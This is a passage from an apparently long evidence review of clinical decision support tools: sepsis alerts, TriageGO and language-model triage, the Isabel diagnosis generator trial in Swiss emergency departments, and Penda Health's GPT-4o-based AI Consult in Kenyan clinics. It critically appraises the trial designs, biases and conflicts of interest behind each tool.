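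Fewer trials have taken place in emergency departments, and their results are mixed. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports a stepped-wedge trial in four children's emergency departments in 2022 and 2023. A machine-learning model used data available on arrival and two hours later to identify children who were not yet in shock but were at high risk of it. The main outcome was whether a child received antibiotics and a rapid dose of fluid within an hour of a clinician suspecting sepsis.

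This happened for 39.0% of children with the alert and 38.9% without it (adjusted odds ratio 1.07, interval 0.61 to 1.88). There was also no significant difference in how many children developed shock with low blood pressure or how quickly they received antibiotics. Clinicians found the tool valuable and unobtrusive, and the departments were still using it six months later, even though it had not significantly changed treatment.

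The trial could have missed some benefits. The analysis included only 1,331 of 200,354 visits because it was limited to children for whom there was concern about sepsis. The one-hour clock started when a clinician suspected sepsis, so an alert that made clinicians suspect it sooner would also have started the clock sooner, without improving the measured result. The result on shock avoids this problem, but its interval ran from about half the odds of shock to more than twice the odds.

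Two trials in adults were more favourable. The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes one of them, a cluster-randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand. The result was a process measure, the share of patients with sepsis who received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, which was 68% with a machine-learning alert and about 60% under standard care.

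The other trial used the original Epic model in the emergency department of MetroHealth in Cleveland. Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* reports that patients received antibiotics sooner with the alert, without an increase in harmful treatment. They also spent more days alive and out of hospital, according to Relias Media's *Two Similar Studies, Two Different Conclusions*. Yasir Tarabichi, who led the study, regarded the model as one part of the hospital's response to sepsis, which included sending the alert to pharmacists as well as doctors. The same model had done badly in Michigan and Houston, so a hospital may get some benefit from an inaccurate model if staff know what to do when it alerts them. But this result comes from one hospital and needs repeating elsewhere.

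### Why observational studies look better

A meta-analysis of seven randomised trials of sepsis alerts, all published by June 2024 and so before SCREEN, found that the odds of death were 0.84 times as high with an alert as without one (interval 0.60 to 1.18). This result is consistent with the 17% and 18% reductions reported from San Diego and Johns Hopkins, but too imprecise to confirm them. The alerts also brought antibiotics forward by only about five minutes on average (interval 26 minutes sooner to 17 minutes later), which is unlikely to prevent one death in six.

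Most of the evidence from emergency departments is observational. Of the 22 studies (19,580 patients) in the 2024 review *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, only one was a randomised trial. Besides the selection problem in the TREWS comparison, two other biases can inflate the apparent benefit of alerts in observational studies.

Honeyford and colleagues analysed more than 600,000 patients with serious infections at three English trusts that had introduced sepsis screening tools, one of them on paper. Before adjustment, deaths were lower after the tool's introduction at all three trusts. After adjustment for earlier trends and differences between patients, only one trust had a clear overall reduction, with odds of death 14% lower (interval 5% to 21%). At another, deaths were already falling before the alert was introduced.

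The trust with the clear reduction used an alert that included blood test results as well as vital signs, which may have made it more accurate. Deaths there had been rising beforehand, so another change at the same time could also have reversed the trend. At the other two trusts, older patients seemed to benefit more than younger ones. The researchers also checked patients with bleeding from the upper gut, whom a sepsis alert should not affect, and found no similar fall in deaths.

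An alert can lower the recorded death rate from sepsis without saving anyone, by adding milder cases to the count. Suppose a hospital records 100 patients with sepsis in a year and 12 of them die. An alert then prompts doctors to test and treat 20 more patients with milder illness, who would not previously have been labelled as having sepsis. One of them dies of something else, and the other 19 would have recovered without the alert. The hospital now records 13 deaths among 120 patients, so the death rate has fallen from 12% to 10.8%, a relative fall of about 10%. Randomised trials can have the same problem if researchers count deaths only among patients who end up with the label. SCREEN avoided it by counting deaths among everyone the software screened.

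Observational studies have had mixed results. *Assessing the early sepsis warning system in the emergency department* (2025) compares patients with sepsis treated before and after a hospital introduced an alert, 4,028 in total. Lactate testing rose from 10% to 39% of patients and admissions to intensive care fell from 11.9% to 9.3%, but deaths hardly changed (8.85% before and 8.39% after).

The randomised trials are limited by their size. Detecting the fall in deaths that San Diego reported, from about 11.2% to 9.3%, would take about 4,000 patients with sepsis in each group, even if individual patients were randomised. The seven pooled trials had 3,409 patients with sepsis in total. Sepsis occurs in about 3% of hospital encounters, so a large enough trial would have to screen roughly 240,000 encounters.

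Honeyford's team interviewed 22 health professionals, who found alerts less useful in intensive care and the resuscitation area of the emergency department, where senior staff watch very sick patients closely. Less experienced staff said that alerts made them more confident to investigate and to call a senior colleague. If this is right, a hospital-wide average could hide a benefit on wards with fewer senior doctors, although nobody has tested this in a trial.

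The SEPTIC trial tested who should receive the alert. It enrolled 25,668 emergency patients who met SIRS criteria at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospitals and randomised each patient to an alert for the nurse, the prescribing clinician, both or neither. The software recorded hidden alerts for patients without a visible one, so the researchers could measure time from the same point for everyone. A companion trial covered 12,284 inpatients, according to Veeva's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Inpatients*.

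The emergency trial finished in July 2024. Syfrah (2023), a website that reproduces trial registry entries, lists a protocol published in August 2025 but no results. The main outcome is whether patients received a lactate test, two blood cultures and a new intravenous antibiotic within three hours of the first alert. A higher rate would not necessarily mean better care, because many patients who meet SIRS criteria do not have sepsis and some of the extra antibiotics would go to people with flu.

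## Machine-learning advice for triage nurses

Unlike a sepsis alert, which covers one illness, advice on triage (sorting arriving patients by urgency) has to cover everyone who comes to an emergency department. Between 2021 and 2023, three American departments introduced TriageGO, a machine-learning tool that suggests an urgency level to the nurse. A study found that nurses then more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and that the typical stay became about 16 minutes shorter. But the study was not randomised and did not establish whether patients' health improved, and some of the researchers had financial ties to the product. The evidence on language models for triage is weaker, because most of it comes from old records.

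### Five levels and two kinds of error

The most common triage scale in the United States is the Emergency Severity Index (ESI). Level 1 is for patients who need life-saving treatment immediately, and level 2 is for those at high risk who should not wait. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resources the patient will need, such as blood tests, a scan or a drip. Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. A patient with stomach pain who will need blood tests and a scan is level 3, and a patient with a twisted ankle who needs only an X-ray is level 4.

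A patient's triage level largely determines how long they wait. In *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, Wong and Wong (2026) list the target times in Hong Kong's public hospitals, which use a similar five-level scale. Patients should receive treatment immediately at level 1, within 10 minutes at level 2, within 30 minutes at level 3, within two hours at level 4 and within three hours at level 5.

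Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, which can delay treatment for a heart attack or a stroke. Over-triage means rating a patient as more urgent than they are, which can take a bed and a doctor's time from someone who needs them more. A study of triage has to report both errors, because a nurse could avoid almost all under-triage by assigning everyone to level 2, but the levels would then be useless.

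ACEP Now's *Data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage* (2023) describes a study of 5.3 million visits to 21 American hospitals. Sax and colleagues compared each patient's Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level with the care recorded, and found that one patient in three had the wrong level. Nurses had assigned only 66% of the patients who needed life-stabilising treatment to level 1 or 2. Level 3 is a particular problem because it holds 50% to 70% of all patients, who face long waits and an uncertain course.

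### How TriageGO suggests a level

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes TriageGO, which estimates a patient's risk of critical care (admission to intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery within 12 hours of leaving the department, and admission to hospital. It uses information that the nurse collects anyway or that is already in the record: age, sex, means of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and current medical problems.

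The tool is a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient's oxygen level is below 92% and whether the patient is over 65, to match the patient with a group of similar past patients. The tree's estimate is the share of that group who went to intensive care. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of past visits, and the forest averages their estimates so that one odd tree has little influence.

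The software then converts the risks into a level. It suggests level 1 or 2 if the risk of critical care or emergency surgery passes a set threshold. Otherwise it uses the risk of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5. If the threshold for level 2 were a 10% risk of critical care (an invented figure), a breathless 74-year-old with an estimated risk of 14% would get level 2. A 25-year-old with a sore throat, a negligible risk of critical care and a 1% risk of admission would get level 5.

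The suggestion appears within seconds, with a short written explanation. The software bases the explanation on Shapley values, which divide the difference between this patient's risk and the average risk among the facts that contributed to it. The nurse then chooses the triage level and is free to disagree with the suggestion.

TriageGO therefore uses a different basis for levels 3 to 5 than the ESI does. A young adult with a kidney stone may need blood tests, a scan and a drip, which would put them at level 3 under the ESI, but they will probably go home the same day, so TriageGO may suggest level 4. This is intentional. Scott Levin, one of the developers, says in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* that the tool helps nurses confidently identify more low-risk patients. Those patients can then go to a faster part of the department,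 where they often don't need a bed.

### Three departments before and after

Taylor and colleagues published the main evaluation of the tool in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. They compared the 180 days before its introduction with the 180 days after it at three departments of one health system, 174,648 visits in all. Levin and colleagues reuse the data and give these figures:

| | Before | After |
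|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

After adjusting for other differences between the periods, Taylor and colleagues attributed 15.6 minutes of the reduction in length of stay to the tool. According to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article on the study, patients also reached their first care area sooner. Nurses became better at recognising patients who later needed critical care. This gain is more convincing because they did not achieve it by simply calling more patients urgent; the number at levels 1 and 2 hardly changed (22,769 before and 22,721 after).

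The tool's benefit depends on nurses taking its advice, and some took it much more often than others. Nurses who usually agreed with the tool did better than the tool alone, while those who seldom agreed did worse. Taylor and colleagues caution that the nurses who usually agreed may simply have been better nurses. An accurate nurse and an accurate tool will often choose the same triage level even if the tool has no influence on the nurse, so the comparison does not show that following the advice improves a nurse's judgement.

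The before-and-after design does not rule out other explanations. Two consecutive 180-day periods cover opposite halves of the year, so each site compares roughly a winter with a summer. The first site started in May 2021, so its "before" period covered a pandemic winter. The sites started at different times, which reduces the problem, but three sites are too few to remove it.

One result also seems too large for a triage tool. Patients in the most urgent group left for critical care more than two hours sooner. That wait depends heavily on whether intensive care has a free bed, which a triage level cannot change, so something else in the hospitals had probably improved too. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Cheng, 2026) rates the study's evidence as "Good", which is generous for this design.

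Several of the researchers had a stake in the result. Johns Hopkins University, where the tool originated, licensed it for sale, and Levin and Jeremiah Hinson, a co-author of the 2025 study, are entitled to royalties. Both now work for a subsidiary of Danaher. Danaher also owns Beckman Coulter, which bought the company behind TriageGO. Taylor reports research funding from Beckman Coulter. These ties are a good reason to want a randomised trial by an independent team, though they do not make the findings wrong.

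### What the shorter stays were worth

Levin and colleagues' 2026 study, which Danaher funded, estimates the tool's financial effect on the same three departments. Revenue rose from $138.3 million to $153.7 million, mainly because the departments treated 9.6% more patients. The researchers measured revenue but estimated costs, using two methods.

A hospital manager would treat about 70% of the costs as fixed, since the department needs staff and equipment day and night however many patients come. Extra patients then cost little, and the operating margin (revenue minus costs) rose by $12.6 million. Public-policy studies usually assume that every visit costs the same, and on that assumption the margin rose by only $0.9 million. If the tool makes a crowded department 5% more efficient, the hospital would break even paying $66.02 per visit for it by the first method and $4.69 by the second. In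 a department that already meets demand, shorter stays bring in no new patients, and the break-even price is $8.00 by the first method.

The $12.6 million probably overstates even the hospital's gain, because it credits the tool with every additional visit. The study's own model of a crowded department holds total hours of care constant, so stays that are 5% shorter make room for about 5% more patients, roughly half of the actual increase. The rest may have come from patients returning after the pandemic. At the model's price of $66.02 per visit, 5% more visits are worth about $5.6 million. Patients and insurers pay this money, so it is income for the hospital, not a saving for the health system.

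### Other trained models

Other machine-learning tools also rank patients well, but few studies show what happens when nurses use them. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, pooled four studies of adults and found an area under the curve of 0.874 for predicting critical illness or deterioration. They calculated, from assumed thresholds rather than observed results, that such tools could lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical cases and 45 to 120 more false escalations per 10,000 visits. These projections differ from the experience with TriageGO, which moved patients mainly towards the less urgent levels.

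In an earlier prospective study, *Development and validation of a practical machine-learning triage algorithm* (2021), staff who had a model's advice mis-triaged 0.9% of patients, compared with 1.2% under the usual system, a difference of three patients per 1,000.

It is uncertain whether a nurse and a model together do better than the model alone. In a study by Nover and colleagues (2025), as summarised by the medical reference service epocrates, triage nurses predicted whether each patient would be admitted. Over 46,912 visits, nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%, and combining the two did not improve on the model. However, admission is a narrower question than urgency, and a model with data from 1.8 million past visits has an obvious advantage in predicting it.

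*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) is the only one of these studies to report a large fall in deaths. Boğa divided 18,000 patients at one Istanbul hospital among the ESI, the Manchester Triage System (a European scale with a flowchart for each complaint) and Infermedica, a commercial program that asks about symptoms. The odds of dying in the department were 0.39 times as high with Infermedica as with the Manchester system (interval 0.32 to 0.47).

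This result is not credible as it stands. With 6,000 patients in each group, an interval that narrow requires roughly 500 deaths across both groups, or about 4% of patients. But the study lasted only 23 days, and it excluded everyone with unstable vital signs or an immediate need for life-saving treatment, so deaths in the department should have been rare.

A larger test of machine-learning triage may come from Kaiser Permanente in Northern California. AHRQ's *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department* describes a project led by Dana Sax to build a tool and introduce it in 21 emergency departments. Her team plans to measure how soon critically ill patients receive care and how long patients stay. The team found that Black patients had 20% greater odds of mis-triage than white patients, and it will also check the models for bias.

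### Language models on past cases

A language model can read the nurse's free-text note, and a hospital can try one without training it on local records. One of the largest tests of this kind comes from a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, gave seven models the age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs of 39,375 patients and asked for an ESI level. They compared the answers with the levels 25 emergency physicians had assigned at the time.

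Their main measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It weights each error by the square of its size, so confusing level 1 with level 5 counts 16 times as much as confusing level 1 with level 2.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Same level as the physician | Average difference in level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.467 | 59.4% | −0.22 |
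| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | 43.6% | −0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 | 48.0% | −0.46 |
| Qwen | 0.304 | 36.7% | −0.67 |
| Grok | 0.261 | 34.2% | −0.74 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 | 39.5% | −0.26 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | 40.1% | −0.15 |

A negative difference means the model chose a more urgent level than the physician. All seven models over-triaged on average, Grok by about three-quarters of a level. Newer models have replaced these, so the scores probably understate what current ones can do. The models also had less information than the physicians, because staff had not recorded every patient's vital signs.

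Test conditions can matter as much as the model. In Hong Kong, Wong and Wong tested an earlier version of DeepSeek on 236 patients and found a kappa of 0.801 against the consensus of senior nurses. Those nurses read the same notes as the model, whereas the Greek physicians had seen the patients. The Hong Kong sample also included extra patients from the rarest triage levels, which tends to raise kappa.

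Wong and Wong then let the model look up the local triage guidelines and similar past cases before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Kappa rose to 0.902, about as high as the agreement between two expert nurses (0.887). Over-triage fell from 28.8% of patients to 12.7%, and under-triage stayed below 2%. Among 130 patients who turned out to be seriously ill, the model with retrieval flagged 124 and the original triage nurses flagged 117. This is promising, but the difference was seven patients at one hospital.

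Average agreement can hide errors at level 1, the most urgent level. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a test of five models on American triage categories, the most accurate model, Gemini 3 Flash, put 78% of the true level 1 patients in level 2. This is mainly a danger in less obvious cases, since nurses rarely need software to recognise emergencies such as a patient who has stopped breathing. The study also repeated cases with only the patient's stated gender changed. DeepSeek's answer changed in 12.0% of cases, and it was about twice as likely to give the less urgent level to the woman as to the man.

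A patient's age can also distort a model's answers. In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) used 228,104 visits to test GPT-5-mini. They showed it the notes of two children at a time and asked which child was more urgent. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the pair was an infant and an adolescent, it was right 89% of the time if the infant was more urgent, but only 52% if the adolescent was.

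### What tests on records leave out

These tests usually score a model against the triage level that a nurse or doctor chose at the time. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* points out that a widely used American dataset treats nurses' initial assessments as correct, although they are prone to mistakes. If one level in three is wrong, as Sax and colleagues found, a model can be marked wrong for a correct answer, and one that matched every recorded level would repeat every human error. Judging against patient outcomes can also mislead, because a patient whom the nurse correctly rates as level 2 may recover thanks to prompt treatment, never need intensive care, and so look over-triaged.

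A finished record also contains more than the nurse knew at the start. Narang and colleagues used notes that doctors wrote after triage. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models a conversation between nurse and patient piece by piece and asked for a triage level at five points. Agreement was lower at every point than on completed records. The models picked up relevant facts from later answers but did not revise the level accordingly, and their choices clustered in the middle of the scale. A language model wrote most of the conversations, so real ones might give a different result.

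None of these tests involved a nurse who could accept or reject the advice, so they cannot measure automation bias or the time spent reading the advice. They also score each patient separately, while triage sets an order among everyone waiting. The Hong Kong hospital sees about 300 patients a day. If the plain model's over-triage rate held there, the model would put almost 90 of them in a more urgent group than the expert nurses would have chosen, and the patients behind them would wait longer. Even a model that never missed a critical patient could harm people by delaying others, and only a trial that measured waiting times and outcomes for the whole department would detect this.

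## A diagnosis generator in four Swiss emergency departments

Between June 2022 and June 2023, four Swiss emergency departments took part in a randomised trial of Isabel Pro, a program that suggests possible diagnoses. Nurses prompted the doctors to use it, and the doctors did so for 93% of eligible patients, but their diagnoses were no better on the trial's main measure. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but it shows that a program's accuracy on test cases is a poor predictor of its value to patients.

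### From typed symptoms to a list of diagnoses

Isabel began as a program for children's doctors in Britain. The doctor enters the patient's age and sex, then types the main symptoms and findings as free text, such as "upper abdominal pain", "fever" and "vomiting". The software looks up synonyms for each phrase, such as "upper stomach pain", and searches a database for the diseases that match the most symptoms. It then lists possible diagnoses and flags the life-threatening ones. Unlike the Leeds abdominal pain program, Isabel accepts almost any complaint.

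Isabel Healthcare's *Isabel DDx FAQs* presents the program as a way for uncertain doctors to broaden the differential diagnosis, the set of diagnoses they are considering. The trial's protocol, *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality* (Marcin, Hautz and colleagues, 2023), cites evidence that doctors most often reach a wrong diagnosis when they never considered the right one.

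### Accuracy on test cases

In *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* (Riches, Panagioti and colleagues, 2016), Isabel's lists included the correct diagnosis, in any position, in 89% of cases, compared with 70% for all the programs reviewed. Only three of the 36 articles involved doctors using a program on patients in real time.

Before relying on the German version of Isabel Pro, the Swiss team tested it on 100 cases, half from a textbook and half from the records of Bern's university hospital (*Is language an issue?*, Marcin, Lüthi and colleagues, 2023). It listed the correct diagnosis in 82 cases, but it offered about 38 suggestions per case, and the correct one was among the first three in only 37 cases.

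Two features of the test made Isabel look better than it would in practice. The investigators who chose which symptoms to enter already knew the diagnosis, and the hospital cases were ones the emergency doctors had diagnosed correctly. The investigators separately examined 19 patients whose diagnosis had changed by the time they left hospital. Isabel listed the right diagnosis for nine of them and placed it among its first five suggestions for four. The sample is small, but these are the patients a diagnosis generator is supposed to help.

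Doctors do add correct diagnoses after reading Isabel's suggestions for written cases. In *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late* (2021), Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues gave 16 written cases to 190 medical students, residents (doctors in specialist training) and practising physicians. Among those who consulted Isabel after reading the whole case, the share of diagnosis lists that included the correct diagnosis rose from 21% to 30%.

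The gain was smaller with real patients. In *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* (Ramnarayan, Winrow and colleagues, 2006), junior doctors in four British children's units could consult Isabel when they felt unsure. Among 104 patients, the share whose doctor had overlooked a diagnosis that an expert panel considered essential fell from 45.2% at the doctor's first attempt to 32.7% after consulting Isabel. However, Isabel prompted the doctor to consider the patient's eventual diagnosis in only three cases. Two of the researchers later held shares in the company that sells Isabel.

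### The DDX-BRO trial

Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025) report the DDX-BRO trial in *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*. In this cluster-randomised crossover trial, whole departments switched back and forth between Isabel and usual care. The researchers randomly assigned each department to one of two schedules of six periods, each about two months long. Two departments had Isabel while the other two did not, so a winter wave of infections would have affected both groups. This design avoids the main weakness of a stepped-wedge trial.

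The trial enrolled adults with abdominal pain, fainting, a fever of unknown origin or a vague complaint such as weakness. These problems are common and have many possible causes, and doctors have no standard series of tests for them as they do for chest pain. The researchers excluded patients in immediate danger, those whose known condition had worsened and those referred by another doctor with a diagnosis. They screened 15,845 patients and analysed 1,204, of whom 559 arrived during Isabel periods and 645 during usual-care periods.

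In Isabel periods, a study nurse entered the patient's details and main symptom. A resident then took the history, examined the patient, added the relevant findings and received a list of suggested diagnoses before deciding on further tests. Nurses reminded residents at least twice if necessary. In both groups, the resident discussed every case with a consultant, a senior emergency doctor, before the patient left the department.

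The main outcome, which the researchers called diagnostic quality risk, was whether a patient had any of four events within 14 days: death, unscheduled medical care, a change of diagnosis, or an unexpected move to intensive care within 24 hours of admission. The staff who assessed these outcomes did not know which patients' doctors had used Isabel.

To check that the composite measured diagnostic quality, senior emergency doctors reviewed the full records of 50 patients who had the outcome and 50 who did not. They found a missed opportunity to make the right diagnosis in 54% of the patients with the outcome and 4% of those without it.

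| Within 14 days | Usual care (645 patients) | With Isabel (559 patients) | Adjusted odds ratio (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic quality risk | 119 (18%) | 100 (18%) | 0.96 (0.71 to 1.30) |
| Diagnosis changed | 60 (9%) | 41 (7%) | 0.73 (0.47 to 1.13) |
| Unscheduled medical care | 68 (11%) | 67 (12%) | 1.21 (0.84 to 1.74) |
| Unexpected intensive care | 1 | 0 | Too few to compare |
| Death | 3 | 2 | Too few to compare |

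More patients in the Isabel group sought unscheduled care within seven days (10%, compared with 7%; odds ratio 1.60, interval 1.05 to 2.45). The gap was smaller and not significant at three and 14 days, and this was one of 15 secondary comparisons, so the seven-day result could easily be due to chance.

Among women, the diagnosis changed for 7% of those whose doctors used Isabel and 13% of the other women, while men showed no benefit. Hautz and colleagues suggest this may be because women more often have vague symptoms that are hard to diagnose, but they treat the result as a hypothesis for further research.

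### Doctors used the program, but care hardly changed

Low uptake is a likely explanation when decision support fails, as with the X-ray software in Singapore. Doctors seldom use Isabel when it is optional. In the British children's units, junior doctors tried to open it for 8.6% of eligible patients, and slow connections and a shortage of computers often stopped them. *A Novel Use of an Electronic Differential Diagnosis Generator* (Burkett and Todd, 2023) covers an American emergency department that had recently introduced it. Only seven of the 32 clinicians who answered a survey there had used it, according to slides published by Isabel Healthcare (2022).

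In DDX-BRO, residents used Isabel for all but 40 of 559 patients, and leaving those 40 out did not change the result. Although use was compulsory, usage logs and questionnaires suggested that residents almost always used the program as intended rather than as a formality.

Even so, doctors' decisions look almost the same with and without Isabel. At discharge, 79% of patients in the Isabel group had no alternative diagnosis on record, compared with 78% under usual care. CT scans were about as common in both groups (40% and 38%), as were blood tests (95% and 96%), so the program did not cause a surge in tests for rare diseases. Costs and length of stay did not differ significantly either.

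### Few patients could benefit from the list

Under usual care, the diagnosis changed for about nine patients in 100. For the other 91, Isabel could do little more than confirm what the doctor already thought. If it performed as it did on the 19 misdiagnosed patients in Bern, it would list the right diagnosis for four or five of the nine, and would place it among its first five suggestions for about two. The doctor would still have to recognise the right diagnosis among several dozen suggestions. In the British children's units, doctors ignored an appropriate diagnosis on Isabel's list in five cases.

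Experienced doctors may also doubt they need the help. For *Electronic Diagnostic Support in Emergency Physician Triage*, Sibbald, Abdulla and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian emergency physicians who had received Isabel's suggestions before seeing each patient. Many complained of irrelevant suggestions, such as a blocked blood supply to the gut in a 25-year-old with stomach pain. All 13 found it hard to imagine making an error that the program could correct.

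The list may have come too late to influence the residents, who had already taken a history and examined the patient. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* reports a randomised study in which 297 family doctors diagnosed simulated patients. Suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before gathering more information (odds ratio 1.31, interval 1.03 to 1.66), but the improvement was not significant when doctors saw them after making a diagnosis (1.10, interval 0.88 to 1.37).

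However, showing the list earlier in DDX-BRO would not necessarily have helped, because the evidence on timing is mixed. In the Canadian study of written cases, people who used Isabel early listed more possible diagnoses, but those who used it late reached the correct diagnosis more often (30%, compared with 25%).

### Senior doctors reviewed every case

A consultant who hears about each patient can catch some diagnoses a resident misses, which leaves less for software to add. Hautz and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the result, and earlier studies support it. In the Canadian study, late use of Isabel increased the share of correct lists by 13 percentage points among students, 8 among residents and 5 among practising physicians. In the British units, the number of workups the panel judged unsafe fell from 28 to 17 among the most junior doctors, but only from 19 to 17 among the more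 senior ones.

Isabel might therefore help more in a clinic where an inexperienced doctor works alone, but DDX-BRO did not test this. For departments where consultants already review each case, the trial measured the relevant benefit, the gain over existing practice.

### A loose outcome and a small sample

Unscheduled care was the most common component of the composite outcome, and patients return for many reasons besides a wrong diagnosis. In *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers*, which covers five children's emergency departments, reviewers found a missed diagnostic opportunity in only 3.0% of the return visits that led to a hospital admission.

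A change of diagnosis is a closer but still imperfect measure. Marcin, Werthmüller and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the trial's 1,204 patients in *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine*. The two doctors who decided whether a diagnosis had really changed agreed only moderately when they rated the same 100 cases (kappa 0.4). The analysis counted the 303 patients with no record of later care as unchanged, although some of their diagnoses may have been wrong. A changed diagnosis also doesn't always mean that the first one was an error, because an illness can become easier to recognise as it develops. Random mistakes in classifying diagnoses as right or wrong make a real benefit look smaller.

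The sample size makes the problem worse. The researchers calculated it by assuming that the share of patients with a diagnostic quality risk would fall from 12% to 7%. They based this five-point fall on before-and-after studies in the review by Riches and colleagues, whose pooled result was a standardised difference of 0.15. That is equivalent to an odds ratio of about 1.3, which would reduce the share only from 12% to about 9.5%.

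The validation figures also show that the five-point target was ambitious. If 54% of the patients with the outcome had a missed diagnostic opportunity, they made up about ten in every 100 patients in the trial. To lower the score by five points, Isabel would have had to prevent half of these missed opportunities and the outcomes that followed. Preventing a quarter would have lowered it by about 2.5 points, which the trial could not reliably detect.

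The trial's confidence interval is compatible with a true rate of about 14% to 23% with Isabel, compared with 18% without it. The fall in changed diagnoses from 9% to 7% may be due to chance. A trial would need about 3,000 patients per group to detect a difference of that size reliably, even if it randomised individual patients. DDX-BRO therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

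### An older kind of software

In the University of Bern's *AI cannot prevent misdiagnoses*, Hautz concludes that "the AI available at the moment will not solve the problem of misdiagnosis". The trial tested only one program, which matches symptoms to diseases, so it does not support such a broad claim. Hautz and colleagues note that software might have a different effect if it explained its suggestions or discussed the case with the doctor. Isabel's maker has since announced a version with ChatGPT integration, so the trial's result may not apply to its current product.

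Newer software is not necessarily more accurate. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* compares a dedicated diagnostic program with two language models on 36 cases. Without laboratory results, the dedicated program listed the right diagnosis in 56% of cases and the language models in 42% and 39%, though the differences could be due to chance. Language models have improved since that study.

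A more accurate program would help if Isabel's lists lacked the diagnoses that the Swiss doctors missed, but much less if the doctors passed over the right diagnosis on the list. Hautz and colleagues logged every list, so they can count how often the lists included the diagnosis the patient had after 14 days, but they left that count for a separate paper.

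## Language-model advice in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult, a tool that a network of Kenyan clinics built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, comments on what the clinician has already written and interrupts only for serious problems. The doctors in the Swiss trial, by contrast, had to enter their findings into Isabel and then look through several dozen suggested diagnoses. In a study of AI Consult covering about 40,000 visits, doctors who read the notes found fewer errors among clinicians who had the tool. A randomised trial then found no significant difference in how often treatment failed, but it was too small to detect the modest benefit such advice could plausibly bring.

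### From a button to automatic checks

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that offer primary and urgent care day and night. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship, see most of the patients, often without a senior colleague to consult.

Penda first tried rules, adding decision trees for common conditions to its electronic records in 2019 and 2020. Within a year, adherence to national guidelines rose from about 40% to over 90%, according to Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Other improvement work at the same time may explain part of the rise. The rules covered few conditions, and officers still made many errors in taking histories, diagnosing and treating.

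The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when the clinician clicked a button. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Clinicians often skipped it when a case looked familiar. Any tool that gives advice only on request has this weakness, because clinicians who are confident in a wrong decision have no reason to ask.

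Advice from the first version was mostly sound. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had clicked the button. The model made false or inaccurate statements in 50 of them. In one case, it misread "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision.

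The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and in 67 of these (58%) the advice appeared at least partly in the final notes. Clinicians acted on helpful advice in only about 22% of the cases where it could have reduced a risk. Part of this gap probably comes from how the reviewers counted, rather than from clinicians being more willing to follow bad advice than good. An audit of the most serious cases found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. That treatment would have stayed in the notes without any advice.

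In January 2025 Penda rebuilt the tool so that clinicians no longer had to ask for advice. When a clinician finishes a key part of the record, such as the main complaint, the diagnosis or the drugs, and moves to another field, the software removes the patient's identity and sends the rest of the record so far to GPT-4o. The accompanying instructions summarise local guidelines and give examples of good responses. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

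| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell that the clinician can open or ignore |
| Red | A safety-critical problem, such as missing vital signs | A pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing |

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Early versions also showed too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold.

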